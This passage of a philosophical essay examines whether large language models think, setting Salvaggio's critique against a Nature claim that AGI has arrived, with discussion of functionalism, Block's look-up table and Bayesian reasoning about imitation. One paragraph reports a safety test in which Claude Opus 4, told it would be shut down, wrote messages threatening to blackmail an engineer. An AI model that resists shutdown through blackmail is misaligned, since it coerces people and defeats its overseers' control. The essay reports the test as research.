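Salvaggio disagrees with critics who call LLMs useless, though he doubts that they are worth their economic, environmental and social costs. Two weeks after the essay, in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) went further and accepted that agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps, could write code and keep rewriting it until it worked. He wrote that the model mistakes people joke about online are not what users experience every day, and that a system that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job. He bases his criticism instead on issues such as bias, surveillance, labor and the political power of the companies.

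In the first essay Salvaggio conceded that code either runs or doesn't, and that human programmers make errors too. In the follow-up he narrows this concession with the example of a household finance calculator, which might contain a fixed value that suits the single man who had it made but causes overdraft fees for a single mother. The code runs in both cases. He concludes that nobody can reliably document the thinking behind code "created without thinking," so we must treat it as untrustworthy until someone verifies it. That is sensible advice, but reviewers check human code too, and once they have checked a program thoroughly, it matters much less whether its author thought.

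He makes a further concession in *On Flocks*, a Cybernetic Forests reply to Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the 2021 paper that called LLMs stochastic parrots. His "one quibble" is with the claim that LLMs operate without any reference to meaning. Some fields, including media studies, define meaning more broadly, and he tells his audiences that he thinks the text has meaning. This fits his view that the reader does the knowing, just as a forester can learn about past droughts from the rings of a tree that knows nothing about them.

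He also says there that most users cannot distinguish a simulation of coding from thoughtful coding if the products are the same. He sees this as a danger, because people imagine they are doing one thing while doing another that the industry's incentives have shaped. But it also means that the result does not show users the distinction he cares about most.

### His earlier writing on AGI

A year before the essay, Salvaggio was one of sixteen co-authors of a position paper for a machine learning conference. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People assume they agree on what the term means when they do not. Vague concepts lead to bad experiments. People mistake political choices for technical ones, and researchers pursue goals that lack merit because of money or luck. Because the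 promised system is general, developers can put off deciding what it is for, and many communities and academic disciplines have no say.

The trap of bad science comes closest to his later charge of circularity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for external validity, meaning that a test should measure what it is supposed to measure. One of their examples is a group of researchers who took a model's ability to link specific objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination." They add that AI developers define intelligence on their own terms and prefer definitions that suit benchmarks or sales. In the 2026 essay, Salvaggio makes the stronger accusation that the industry uses language to forge the evidence of thought.

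The paper also considers the reply that AGI would be a good goal if people defined it better. It concedes that better definitions might avoid some of the traps, but argues that the word now carries so much cultural weight that even careful researchers who use it will feed the hype. Chen and colleagues defined the term carefully before announcing that AGI had arrived, and readers still disagreed about what they had claimed, which lends the paper's warning some support.

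The paper recommends specific goals, a variety of approaches and wider participation, and nothing in it requires denying that LLMs think. That denial comes from Salvaggio's own writing. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) gave a personal reading of the six traps and said that fine-tuning could produce "better illusions of intelligence." He wrote that this would be a feat of engineering but would not confirm any theory of why the system works.

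In a podcast with co-authors that month, he made the point by contrasting engineers, who ask whether something works, with scientists, who ask whether it works for the reasons they expected. In the host's transcript, Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face also predicted that people would declare AGI achieved, if only because of the money already spent on it. The declaration in *Nature* came eleven months later, though from academics rather than a company selling a model.

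The bridge comparison is persuasive because we can fully explain how a bridge holds up a truck. An engineer can calculate the forces in every beam without attributing any understanding to the bridge. Nobody can yet explain an LLM's answer to a legal question in that detail, so the comparison assumes that a full explanation of the model could also be given without attributing understanding to it.

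The newsletter summary of the 2026 essay proposes replacing the name "thinking machines" with "language engines," which fits Salvaggio's view that names should describe what a machine does. He had already argued that intelligence is one of the AI industry's myths, in a sense he takes from the French critic Roland Barthes. A myth in this sense is an extra layer of meaning, not necessarily a false one, as when people say "baseball" and also mean America. Similarly, a company that says "intelligence" may also suggest judgment and authority that no test has measured.

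He has held this view as the models have changed. While working with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, he wrote that people would need "filters" against seeing human intent in generated text. In September 2026 he wrote in Cybernetic Forests that nothing in the architecture of language models had changed his mind. But the architecture may be the wrong thing to examine. Training shapes what a network computes at least as much as architecture does, and developers have added stages of training since GPT-2, including training on answers that a program can check.

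### How he could know that no current system thinks

Salvaggio treats intelligence as an inner state and says that we have "no concrete way of knowing" whether an LLM's engagement is more than superficial. Yet he also writes that LLMs do not understand problems and that AI cannot discern. If behavior cannot reveal the inner state, good answers don't prove that a model has or lacks it, so he needs some other reason to say that LLMs lack it.

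Salvaggio's most explicit denial may be narrower than it looks. He describes how people examine one another's thinking and reach conclusions together, then says that we need not agree on whether a machine could do this, but "should agree that no system does this now." If "this" refers to the whole social practice, his claim is about something we can observe, and it is reasonable. No LLM takes part in human deliberation the way a colleague does, who has a reputation to lose and must live with the outcome. But the claim does not imply that nothing in the model resembles discernment.

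Salvaggio could also point to language models' failures as evidence that they don't think. Their mistakes may be more revealing than their successes, because engineers train models to give good answers and have no reason to train them to make strange mistakes. This argument is consistent with everything else he says, but it depends on the faults of current models, and people, who can think, also make strange mistakes.

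The best answer he could give is that we know how these systems came about and how they work. When other people behave as if they think, we conclude that they do, because they are built like us and nobody designed them to imitate thinkers. We can explain the same behavior in an LLM another way, since engineers trained it on human writing until its own text looked similar. Salvaggio writes that a procedure designed to produce such text "need not have human thoughts" to do so.

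Salvaggio (2025) develops this answer in *The Black Box Myth*, where he discusses a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down, along with hints that he was having an affair. Salvaggio calls it inevitable that the model then wrote messages threatening blackmail. If the people who wrote the prompt supplied both the motive and the means, their choices explain much of the result.

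Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, uses two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims, as when a chess player expects a program to protect its queen. The design stance bases the prediction on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Salvaggio often takes the intentional stance himself and finds it useful to ask what a model is "trying" to do. He objects to people who take only that stance, because they overlook the designers' decisions. He says a model can produce text without awareness because the text "arises from a known mechanism."

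This gives him a good reason not to treat an LLM's fluent answers as we would treat a person's. But it doesn't fully establish his conclusion, because a system that doesn't need to think in order to write might still think. Someone who was undecided before seeing the model's answers, and then learned that training would produce such answers with or without thought, should remain undecided.

To go further, Salvaggio needs the mechanism itself to rule out discernment, but we know that mechanism well only at the level of the training procedure and the loop that produces tokens. He concedes part of this in the same essay, where he rejects a strict design stance that treats LLMs as completely predictable. He says designers set the range of possible outputs without controlling each one. We don't know how the network settles on one output within that range, and anything like raising and resolving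 doubt would have to happen during that process.

Salvaggio could make the weaker claim that nobody yet has good reason to believe that an LLM discerns anything. That would be consistent with his definition and his doubts about behavior, and it would still support his advice to say "as if" and to be careful about trust, since a patient doesn't need proof that a stranger is incompetent before refusing treatment from him. But it would no longer justify calling an LLM "language without intelligence," as he does in the newsletter.

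## What functionalism says, and whether the Nature claim rests on it

Salvaggio says the claim that AGI has arrived derives from functionalism. If he is right, any good objection to functionalism is also an objection to Chen and colleagues' claim. But philosophers use "functionalism" for a more specific theory than the one he describes, and the claim may not depend on that theory.

### How a role can define a state

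Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this role consists of the state's relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states, and behavior.

Some ordinary words work like this. The philosopher Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, gives the example of "carburetor", which applies to whatever mixes gasoline with air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber. The carburetors in a Ford and a Mercedes may be quite different objects. "Diamond" works differently, because a diamond has to be made of carbon.

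A vending machine shows how a role can define an inner state. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block works through the example of a machine that takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and sells Coke for ten cents. It has two inner states, S1 and S2. A machine table lists what the machine does in each state when it receives each coin.

| Input | Current state | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
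| nickel | S1 | nothing | S2 |
| dime | S1 | a Coke | S1 |
| nickel | S2 | a Coke | S1 |
| dime | S2 | a Coke and a nickel | S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer inserts a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine moves to S2. If the customer then inserts a dime, the machine releases a Coke and a nickel in change and returns to S1. The same dime would have produced a Coke and no change in S1, so the effect of a coin depends on the machine's state.

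The table fully defines S2. It is the state the machine enters when it receives a nickel in S1. In S2, a nickel yields a Coke, a dime yields a Coke and change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. We could call S2 "having five cents of credit." The definition mentions no gears or circuits. Because it refers to S1, the two states have to be defined together.

As a crude illustration, Block suggests calling S1 the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. He adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything. Functionalists instead make this kind of claim about a much more complicated system.

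### Three versions of the theory

Hilary Putnam developed the machine version in papers of 1960 and 1967. On this view, each creature with a mind has a machine table that describes it, and each of its mental states is one of the states in that table. Putnam thought the right kind of table for a mind would give the probability of each next state. The same input in the same state might lead to one next state with a probability of 0.7 and to another with 0.3.

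The machine version has trouble because people are in many mental states at once. A vending machine's total state is either S1 or S2, but a person can believe that it is raining, want coffee and have a sore knee. If there were 20 beliefs that a person could have or lack independently, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million total states, and no single one of them would be the belief that it is raining.

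David Lewis (1972) found a way to define many states together without treating each combination as a single state. His method starts from a theory of how mental states relate to one another, to stimuli and to behavior. Block illustrates it with a deliberately silly theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The next step is to replace each mental word with a variable and to state that something fits the resulting description. Logicians call the result a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

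∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁ & x₁ causes x₂ & x₁ causes "ouch" & x₂ causes a wrinkled brow)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". A definition of pain needs one more clause:

y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (skin damage causes x₁ & x₁ causes x₂ & x₁ causes "ouch" & x₂ causes a wrinkled brow & y is in x₁)

In words, someone is in pain if there are two states such that skin damage causes the first, the first causes both the second and an "ouch", the second causes a wrinkled brow, and the person is in the first. The words "pain" and "worry" have disappeared from the definition, so it isn't circular, even though each state helps to define the other. For a theory T with n mental states, where xᵢ replaces the word "pain", the general form is:

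y is in pain if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (T(x₁, …, xₙ) & y is in xᵢ)

Block points out that an engineer could satisfy the silly definition with some artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two suitable internal states, and nobody would think the device felt pain. Functionalists reply that the definition leaves out nearly everything we know about pain, such as the desire to be rid of it. Their reply assumes that anything satisfying some fuller definition would feel pain.

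Functionalists disagree about where the richer theory should come from. Lewis and other analytic functionalists take it from common sense, meaning what nearly everyone knows about how beliefs, desires and feelings work. Psychofunctionalists such as Jerry Fodor take it from scientific psychology. For example, a psychologist might explain forgetting by the decay of memory traces and find that stress affects the decay in a particular way. On this view, any process that played the same part in a creature's memory would be trace decay, whatever its chemistry.

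Whether functionalists define mental states by common sense or by human psychology affects which machines count as having them. Common sense describes mental states in broad outline, so a wide range of systems might fit. Block worries that common-sense functionalism is "liberal", meaning that it ascribes minds to things that lack them. A theory drawn from human psychology is much more detailed, so it might exclude an intelligent alien whose memory worked differently from ours. Block calls such a theory "chauvinist". Two functionalists could therefore disagree about whether an LLM has beliefs even if they agreed on every fact about how it was built.

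### The same state in different materials

Definitions of this kind lead to multiple realizability, the claim that the same mental state can occur in different materials, such as neurons or silicon. The vending machine's S2 could be a lever, an electric charge or a clerk with a notepad. Block adds that the machine's parts could be scattered around the world and communicate by radio.

Functionalists used this point against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain is the firing of certain human nerve fibers, a creature without such fibers cannot feel pain, however similar its behavior and inner organization are to ours. Block warns against arguing only from a difference in materials, because things made of different materials can still share a physical property. A wooden spoon and a metal one, for example, can have the same temperature.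 The better argument is that it is hard to think of a physical property that everything in state S2 would share and everything else would lack.

Functionalists can still accept that every particular pain is a physical event. Some, including Lewis in his early work, say that pain in humans is whatever brain state plays the role of pain. Others say that being in pain is having any state that plays that role. On either view, a system with no state that plays the role is not in pain.

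If multiple realizability is true, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from having a mind, but it doesn't follow that any particular machine has one. The same computer chip can run a calculator or a chess program, and a functionalist would judge whether each has a mind by its organization.

### How behaviorism differs

Behaviorists also deny that the material matters, but they leave out the roles that inner states play. Logical behaviorists held that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about how people tend to behave. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, to say that Henry has a toothache is to say that he is disposed to moan and rub his jaw.

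Gilbert Ryle compared such dispositions to the brittleness of a glass, which he took to be only the fact that the glass breaks easily, not something inside it that causes it to break. Functionalists, by contrast, regard mental states as real causes. They also define mental states partly by their effects on one another, which solves a problem that behaviorists could not. Someone who believes it will rain may take no umbrella because he likes getting wet. The belief corresponds to particular behavior only when combined with certain desires.

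Putnam illustrated the difference between behaviorism and functionalism with imaginary "super-super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves out of any tendency to wince, groan or complain. A behaviorist would have to say that they feel nothing. A functionalist can say that bodily injury puts them in a state they want to be rid of, and that a stronger desire to hide it prevents the usual behavior. A behaviorist would also have to say that perfect actors who pretend to be in pain really feel it.

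These examples are weaker as objections to behaviorism about intelligence. A clever person who pretends to be stupid can still give clever answers, and it is hard to see how an unintelligent person could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block therefore formulates what he considers the best behaviorist definition of conversational intelligence: "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. He then tries to describe a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

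### Block's look-up table

Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep that party's answers consistent, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The number of such conversations is finite because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a person can type only so much in an hour.

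The machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge responds, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints the fourth. It continues like this for the hour. Whatever the judge types, the machine gives a sensible answer, so it has the capacity the behaviorist definition requires. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that its clever answers show only how clever the programmers were.

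Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store far more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰. If a conversation is a string of 1,000 characters, less than a page of text, and each character is one of the 26 letters or a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Most are gibberish that a judge might never type, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were worth storing, about 10⁴³¹ would remain. Block reaches a similar figure by assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

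An LLM is not such a look-up table, because a network with a trillion weights is far too small to store a separate reply to every possible conversation of even modest length. It must compute most of its replies in some other way. Tim Maudlin, who raised the table at Daily Nous as an objection to Chen and colleagues, accepts that it is impossibly large but considers its size irrelevant. He takes the table to prove that an unintelligent system can behave intelligently, and LLMs to prove that such a system need not be bigger than the universe. The table supports the first conclusion, but the second assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

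Block also says that size doesn't matter to his argument, because behaviorists offered a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary case can refute a definition. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried adult, we can refute the definition by describing an unmarried woman, whether or not we have met one. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that a behaviorist could amend the definition to require that a system answer sensibly without an explosive search through stored possibilities. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

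Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher who replied to Block in 2005, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. He therefore thinks the example supports a form of behaviorism. Asking the machine whether the window is open shows the appeal of this view. An intelligent speaker in the room would look, but the machine prints an answer that a programmer wrote years earlier, which would be true only by luck. Using language includes connecting words to surroundings, which the machine never does.

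Block has a partial answer. He points out that an intelligent person can be ignorant of recent events, as a castaway would be, and he extends his example from typed conversation to a robot. The robot's table would list a suitable movement or remark for every possible sequence of sights and sounds, with these divided into discrete units so that the list is finite. The robot would turn its head and correctly report that the window was open. If such a robot is possible even in principle, it has all the behavior that Ben-Yami could ask for, yet it only looks up the next entry. Ben-Yami's reply is a good reason to distrust tests that consist only of typed conversation, but it doesn't defend behaviorism against the robot example.

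### Why functionalists can accept the argument

A functionalist can agree with Block that the table has no intelligence. If a woman believes that it will rain tomorrow, that belief can lead her to advise against a picnic, and it would also lead her to say that the garden doesn't need watering if someone mentioned it. In the table, the lines about the picnic and the garden are separate entries. The programmers made the entries consistent, but no single state inside the machine is responsible for both, so nothing in it plays the role of the belief.

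Putnam's version handles this less well than Lewis's. Imagine a vending machine that stores the right output for every sequence of up to 20 coins, which takes more than two million entries. If we group the entries it reaches with five cents of credit as S2 and the rest as S1, the machine fits the four-row table just as the ordinary one does, until the twentieth coin. A functionalist who wants to exclude look-up tables therefore has to require more than the right pattern of total states. The system must also have several distinct states that exist at the same time and each play a causal role, as the states in a realistic psychological theory do.

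Block has doubts about functionalism, and thinks the look-up table argument helps those who share them. He had earlier described a body just like a person's, but with little men in its head. Lights in the head show which sensory nerves are active, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man waits for one combination of light and card, then presses a button that works the motor nerves and, where necessary, changes the card. Together the men carry out the machine table that describes a particular person. Functionalism seems to imply that this body has that person's mental states, which Block finds hard to believe. Some functionalists defended their view by saying that inner differences don't matter if they don't affect behavior, but anyone who accepts the look-up table argument has to give up that defense.

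William Lycan replied to the example by asking readers to imagine being the size of a molecule and standing inside a human brain. They would see molecules bouncing around and might find it just as absurd to think a mind was at work. Block concedes that this changes how people react to the example, but he offers another version, with only one little man, that he thinks avoids Lycan's objection.

In a note to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block concedes that some systems run by little men *are* intelligent, and says that others aren't, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. This is close to a functionalist standard for intelligence. A person could doubt, as Block does, that functionalism explains what pain feels like and still accept something like it as an account of thinking. Chen and colleagues make a claim about intelligence, not feeling, so the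 objection from feeling would not refute them even if they were functionalists.

### Whether Chen and colleagues are functionalists

There is one good piece of evidence that they are. The commentary states that "intelligence is a functional property that can be realized in different substrates," in a passage that the philosopher Edward Feser quotes in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. The commentary also credits Turing with this idea, because he set human biology aside. The connection Salvaggio draws therefore has a basis in the commentary itself. His history is also reasonable, since Turing wrote ten years before Putnam's first paper on the subject, and Putnam and other early functionalists drew on Turing's work.

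But the argument depends little on that sentence. Chen and colleagues use it to show that a machine need not resemble a human brain. They don't specify the causal roles that would make a state a belief or an inference, or try to show that states inside an LLM play those roles. They argue from performance. "We infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving," they write of intelligence in other people, in a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, and they say that the same applies to artificial systems. Many people who reject functionalism would accept the quoted sentence, including identity theorists, who also judge that their neighbors are intelligent by talking to them.

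One can also argue that LLMs have minds while rejecting functionalism. Cappelen and Dever (2025) maintain that ChatGPT is "a complete cognitive agent" and, like Chen and colleagues, start from observations of the system. They state in a heading that they are not functionalists and that nothing in their argument presupposes functionalism.

Salvaggio's essay describes functionalism in two different ways. The first is the behaviorist idea that consistently intelligent behavior is intelligence. Later, Salvaggio says that, for a functionalist, gauging intelligence is merely a matter of collecting evidence that suggests it. This explains how to find out whether something is intelligent rather than what intelligence is. Neither description includes the relations among inner states that distinguish functionalism from behaviorism.

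Salvaggio's complaint that engineers design LLMs to deceive functionalists makes more sense on the standard definition of functionalism than on his own. If consistently intelligent behavior were intelligence, as his definition implies, a machine that behaved that way could not deceive anyone about its intelligence. On the standard definition, a machine can deceive a functionalist by producing the right answers with the wrong internal organization.

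### Behavior as intelligence, or as evidence of it

If the commentary's argument isn't functionalist, it might still be behaviorist. Patrick Lin, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, thought on a quick look that it depends crucially on behaviorism and the Turing test. The physicist Jochen Szangolies accuses Chen and colleagues of switching between treating intelligent behavior as intelligence itself and treating it only as evidence of intelligence.

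If behavior is what intelligence is, then good enough performance settles the question, but Block's table would be intelligent too. If behavior is only evidence of intelligence, the table is no longer a counterexample, since evidence can mislead. But then we need to know what the behavior is evidence of, and why other explanations of it are worse. An author who switched between these readings could claim the certainty of the first and the modesty of the second without addressing the problems with either.

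The word "infer" suggests that Chen and colleagues treat behavior as evidence of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself, as does their remark that no single test is definitive. But a behaviorist who defines intelligence as a disposition to behave in certain ways can also call a single test inconclusive, because someone may pass it by luck. More tests would then give better evidence of the disposition, but the behaviorist would still hold that intelligence is only that disposition.

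Chen and colleagues treat the look-up table as a hypothesis about how a system might produce its answers, and say that the evidence disconfirms it. A behaviorist would have no reason to rule the table out, since a perfect table would satisfy the behaviorist's definition of intelligence as well as a person does. By ruling it out, Chen and colleagues accept that a system could give the right answers and lack intelligence, a view incompatible with behaviorism.

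Other passages are harder to reconcile with this. According to the commentary, having a world model requires only the ability to answer counterfactual questions, which a large enough table has. The commentary also says that people would regard an entity that "responds accurately to any question" as profoundly intelligent, even if it never moved. Block's table could be such an entity. This second remark may only describe how people would react, and they might change their minds if they learned how the entity worked. But Szangolies's accusation is fair when applied to the remark about world models, because that remark is a claim about what is required.

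The commentary's definition of general intelligence allows the same slide, because it refers to "cognitive abilities". If a cognitive ability is just the ability to give correct answers to problems that people solve by thinking, the table has many of them and the definition is behaviorist. If the ability has to involve thinking, the table has none, but then we need some account of what thinking is before we can decide whether an LLM does it. Chen and colleagues could repair most of this by keeping to the second meaning and presenting their evidence as evidence of thinking. Their argument would then be more consistent, but the conclusion would be less "straightforward" than they say it is.

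### Feser's objection to the definition

Feser finds the same weakness in the word "cognitive" and says it makes the definition circular, since people often use the word to mean "requiring intelligence". His main objection is that the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from a simulation of it. He compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. The miner may be right, but meeting his definition doesn't prove it, because pyrite, or fool's gold, would meet it too.

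This is a fair criticism of any attempt to draw the conclusion from the definition alone. But long before anyone knew what gold is made of, people could tell it from pyrite by weighing it, since gold is nearly four times as dense, and by hammering it, since gold flattens and pyrite shatters. Tests can expose a counterfeit even when nobody knows what the real thing consists of. Block likewise says that he can recognize a clear case of the absence of intelligence without a full account of what intelligence is. Given Feser's example, Chen and colleagues therefore need to find tests that a mere simulation would fail. Whether behavior can provide such tests for a system trained on human behavior is a separate problem.

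Feser also says that the definition confuses what intelligence is with what follows from it. Water is liquid at room temperature because of what it is, but being liquid isn't what makes it water. In the same way, he thinks that mathematics, language and science follow from intelligence, which consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. This account is more informative than "breadth and depth", and it fits functionalism surprisingly well, because concepts that contribute to many propositions, and propositions that lead to others, have roles in a system. Feser says that the sentence about different substrates is "not wrong", only unhelpful without a criterion for how far a system may depart from the human pattern.

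He nevertheless denies that any computer could qualify. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however impressive, because it relies on sleight of hand and illusion. Similarly, he argues, computers process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning, an idea he takes from John Searle, who devised the Chinese room. He concludes that the matter is conceptual and that weighing competing explanations is irrelevant.

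The comparison with a conjuror works for magic because an ordinary method is enough to show that something isn't magic, but thinking is different. If neuroscientists explained in complete detail how a brain does arithmetic, nobody would conclude that people only simulate arithmetic. Nerve cells, too, respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to what the signals mean. Feser therefore needs an argument beyond this comparison to show that meaning cannot arise from the organization of such processes in a machine.

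### What a strict functionalist would have to find out

A strict functionalist would first ask which system is supposed to be intelligent. A reader at Leiter Reports objects that Chen and colleagues skip this step. The reader sees no natural reason to count GPT-4 and GPT-5 as two systems, or to count two users' conversations separately, and suspects that these distinctions come from marketing. Functionalists can tell systems apart by looking for states that affect one another. What a user typed ten minutes ago affects what the model computes now in the same conversation, but ordinarily has no effect on a stranger's conversation. That suggests treating a running conversation as the system, rather than the stored weights, which do nothing until someone runs them.

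The next step is to look for states with the right roles. On a rough common-sense account, perception or inference produces a belief, which combines with other beliefs to produce new ones and with desires to produce action. Suppose an LLM reads that a shop closes at five. The question would be whether this puts the network into a state that affects its answers about parking, lunch and the bus home, and whether changing that one state changes all of those answers appropriately. If so, the network has something that at least resembles a belief in its role. If each answer comes from a separate association that happens to agree with the others, the network is closer to Block's table. Evidence on this comes from examining what happens inside LLMs.

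A functionalist would therefore agree with part of Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, which accused Chen and colleagues of treating people and LLMs as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. Functionalism also requires examining what happens inside. But a functionalist would reject Vannacci's claim that token prediction is a sufficient explanation. We can know that an LLM predicts tokens without knowing what inner states lie between the prompt and the token, just as we can know that a machine sells Coke for ten cents without knowing whether it keeps track of credit or consults a list of two million coin sequences.

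Functionalists who examined the same LLM could still disagree about whether it has mental states. One who defines mental states by their common-sense roles might be satisfied with states that work roughly like beliefs and goals. A psychofunctionalist might find that LLMs have nothing corresponding to human memory or attention as psychologists describe them, and so decline to attribute some or all mental states to them. Functionalism alone doesn't commit anyone to Chen's conclusion or Salvaggio's, but a functionalist who learned that an LLM worked like Block's table would have to side with Salvaggio.

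## Whether behavior is good evidence when a system was built to imitate people

Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from what LLMs write and do. Salvaggio calls this circular because engineers use the same tests to build the models and to judge them. Strictly speaking, the charge is wrong, because a circular argument assumes its conclusion, and nobody has to assume that an LLM is intelligent to record that it passed an exam. Building something to pass a test is also often harmless. Manufacturers design life jackets to keep people afloat, and it is still useful for an inspector to check whether they do, because floating is what matters.

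Salvaggio's charge is stronger when applied to tests that treat behavior as a sign of intelligence. A queue outside a restaurant is a sign of good food, unless the owner has paid people to stand in it. Similarly, if training gives LLMs the signs of intelligence whether or not they are intelligent, those signs are weak evidence that they are.

### How much training weakens the evidence

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely an intelligent system is to behave in a certain way, and how likely an unintelligent one is to do the same. Bayes' rule combines these with the probability we started from. If I stands for "the system is intelligent" and B for the behavior, then:

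P(I | B) = P(B | I) · P(I) / [P(B | I) · P(I) + P(B | not I) · P(not I)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 50 percent chance of being intelligent, and that an intelligent system would hold a sensible conversation with probability 0.9. If an unintelligent system would do so with probability 0.01, a sensible conversation raises the probability that the system is intelligent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.005), or 99 percent. If engineers have trained the system on human conversation, so that it would converse sensibly with probability 0.8 even if it were unintelligent, the probability rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53 percent.

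| Behavior | Probability if intelligent | Probability if not | Result from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, no training to imitate | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Conversation, after training to imitate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| A harder test that imitation rarely passes | 0.6 | 0.02 | 97% |

The conversation is equally good in the first two rows, but in the second it is only slight evidence of intelligence. It is never evidence against intelligence. Passing the test in the third row is far stronger evidence than conversing well, even though an intelligent system fails it four times in ten, because an imitator would hardly ever pass.

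Chen and colleagues say that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates. Ten independent results like the one in the second row would raise the probability from 50 to about 76 percent. But such results are rarely independent. If imitation explains one good conversation with a model, it also explains the next, so the second conversation adds almost no evidence. Evidence accumulates much faster from tests that no single shortcut would pass.

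The conclusion also depends on how likely we thought it was before seeing the behavior. In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) apply Bayes' rule to consciousness in machines. They defend inferring consciousness from behavior, but point out that we ask for very little evidence from other people because we are already certain they are conscious. LLMs are physically unlike anything we know to be conscious, so they think we should ask for more. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Someone who starts out 10 percent confident that a system is intelligent would reach 91 percent with the numbers in the first row, but only 11 percent with those in the second.

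The demand that we judge machines by the standard we use for people is ambiguous. It is fair if it means weighing evidence by the same rule, but it doesn't follow that the same amount of evidence should satisfy us in both cases.

### Artificial fruit, mimics and aliens

Tim Maudlin makes a similar argument in the discussion at Daily Nous. He can identify fruit in a grocery store with a quick look. If he learned that many people had been working hard to make things that look like fruit, and that some of these might be on the shelf, a quick look would no longer be enough.

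Suppose 99 percent of real fruit and 95 percent of fake fruit pass a quick look. If one item in a thousand is fake, an item that passes is almost certainly real. If half are fake, an item that passes has only a 51 percent chance of being real, even though the shopper is just as good at telling them apart. Maudlin concludes that it isn't biased to treat a computer's answers differently from a person's, because we know how each came to give its answers.

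A suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open or taste it, but Maudlin allows no such test of behavior. When another reader asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him that a machine was intelligent, he said that results alone could not, and cited the look-up table. The table is a weaker argument than the fruit, because it shows only that an unintelligent system could give the right answers, not that one is likely to. Nobody could build the table, so it hardly affects the estimate of how likely a real machine is to be intelligent.

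He adds that he would more readily attribute intelligence to an alien made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) develop this contrast in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They assume that beings capable of complex communication and cooperation have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe. They argue that if only humans among them were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky, so we should assume that such aliens are conscious unless we find a reason to doubt it.

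They deny that robots and chatbots deserve the same assumption, because many of these are "consciousness mimics." A mimic has outward features that suggest consciousness, but the best explanation of those features is that someone modeled them on a conscious being's for an audience that responds to them. Schwitzgebel introduced the idea in a blog post, *The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), with the example of something that looks like a rattlesnake, which could be a real one, a harmless species that evolved to look like one, or a piece of rubber. In a workshop presentation, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) gave a toy that says hello as a simple example, and noted that a mimic needs to fool only human observers, who are easier to fool than ideal ones. They accept that a mimic might be conscious, but argue that its behavior no longer entitles us to infer that it is.

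The *Nature* commentary's example of an alien that speaks to us by radio shows that intelligence doesn't require a body. But it can't show that we should attribute intelligence to an LLM that sends the same messages, because the LLM, unlike the alien, learned to converse from billions of pages of human writing.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a closely related difficulty in judging sentience, the capacity to feel, which they call the gaming problem. When an animal nurses a wound, that is some evidence of pain, partly because the animal didn't learn the behavior from descriptions of pain. An LLM has learned from a great many such descriptions, so it can produce the usual signs whether or not it feels anything. Palminteri and Wu concede that this makes it hard to find behavior that is informative about LLMs, and compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the saying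 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

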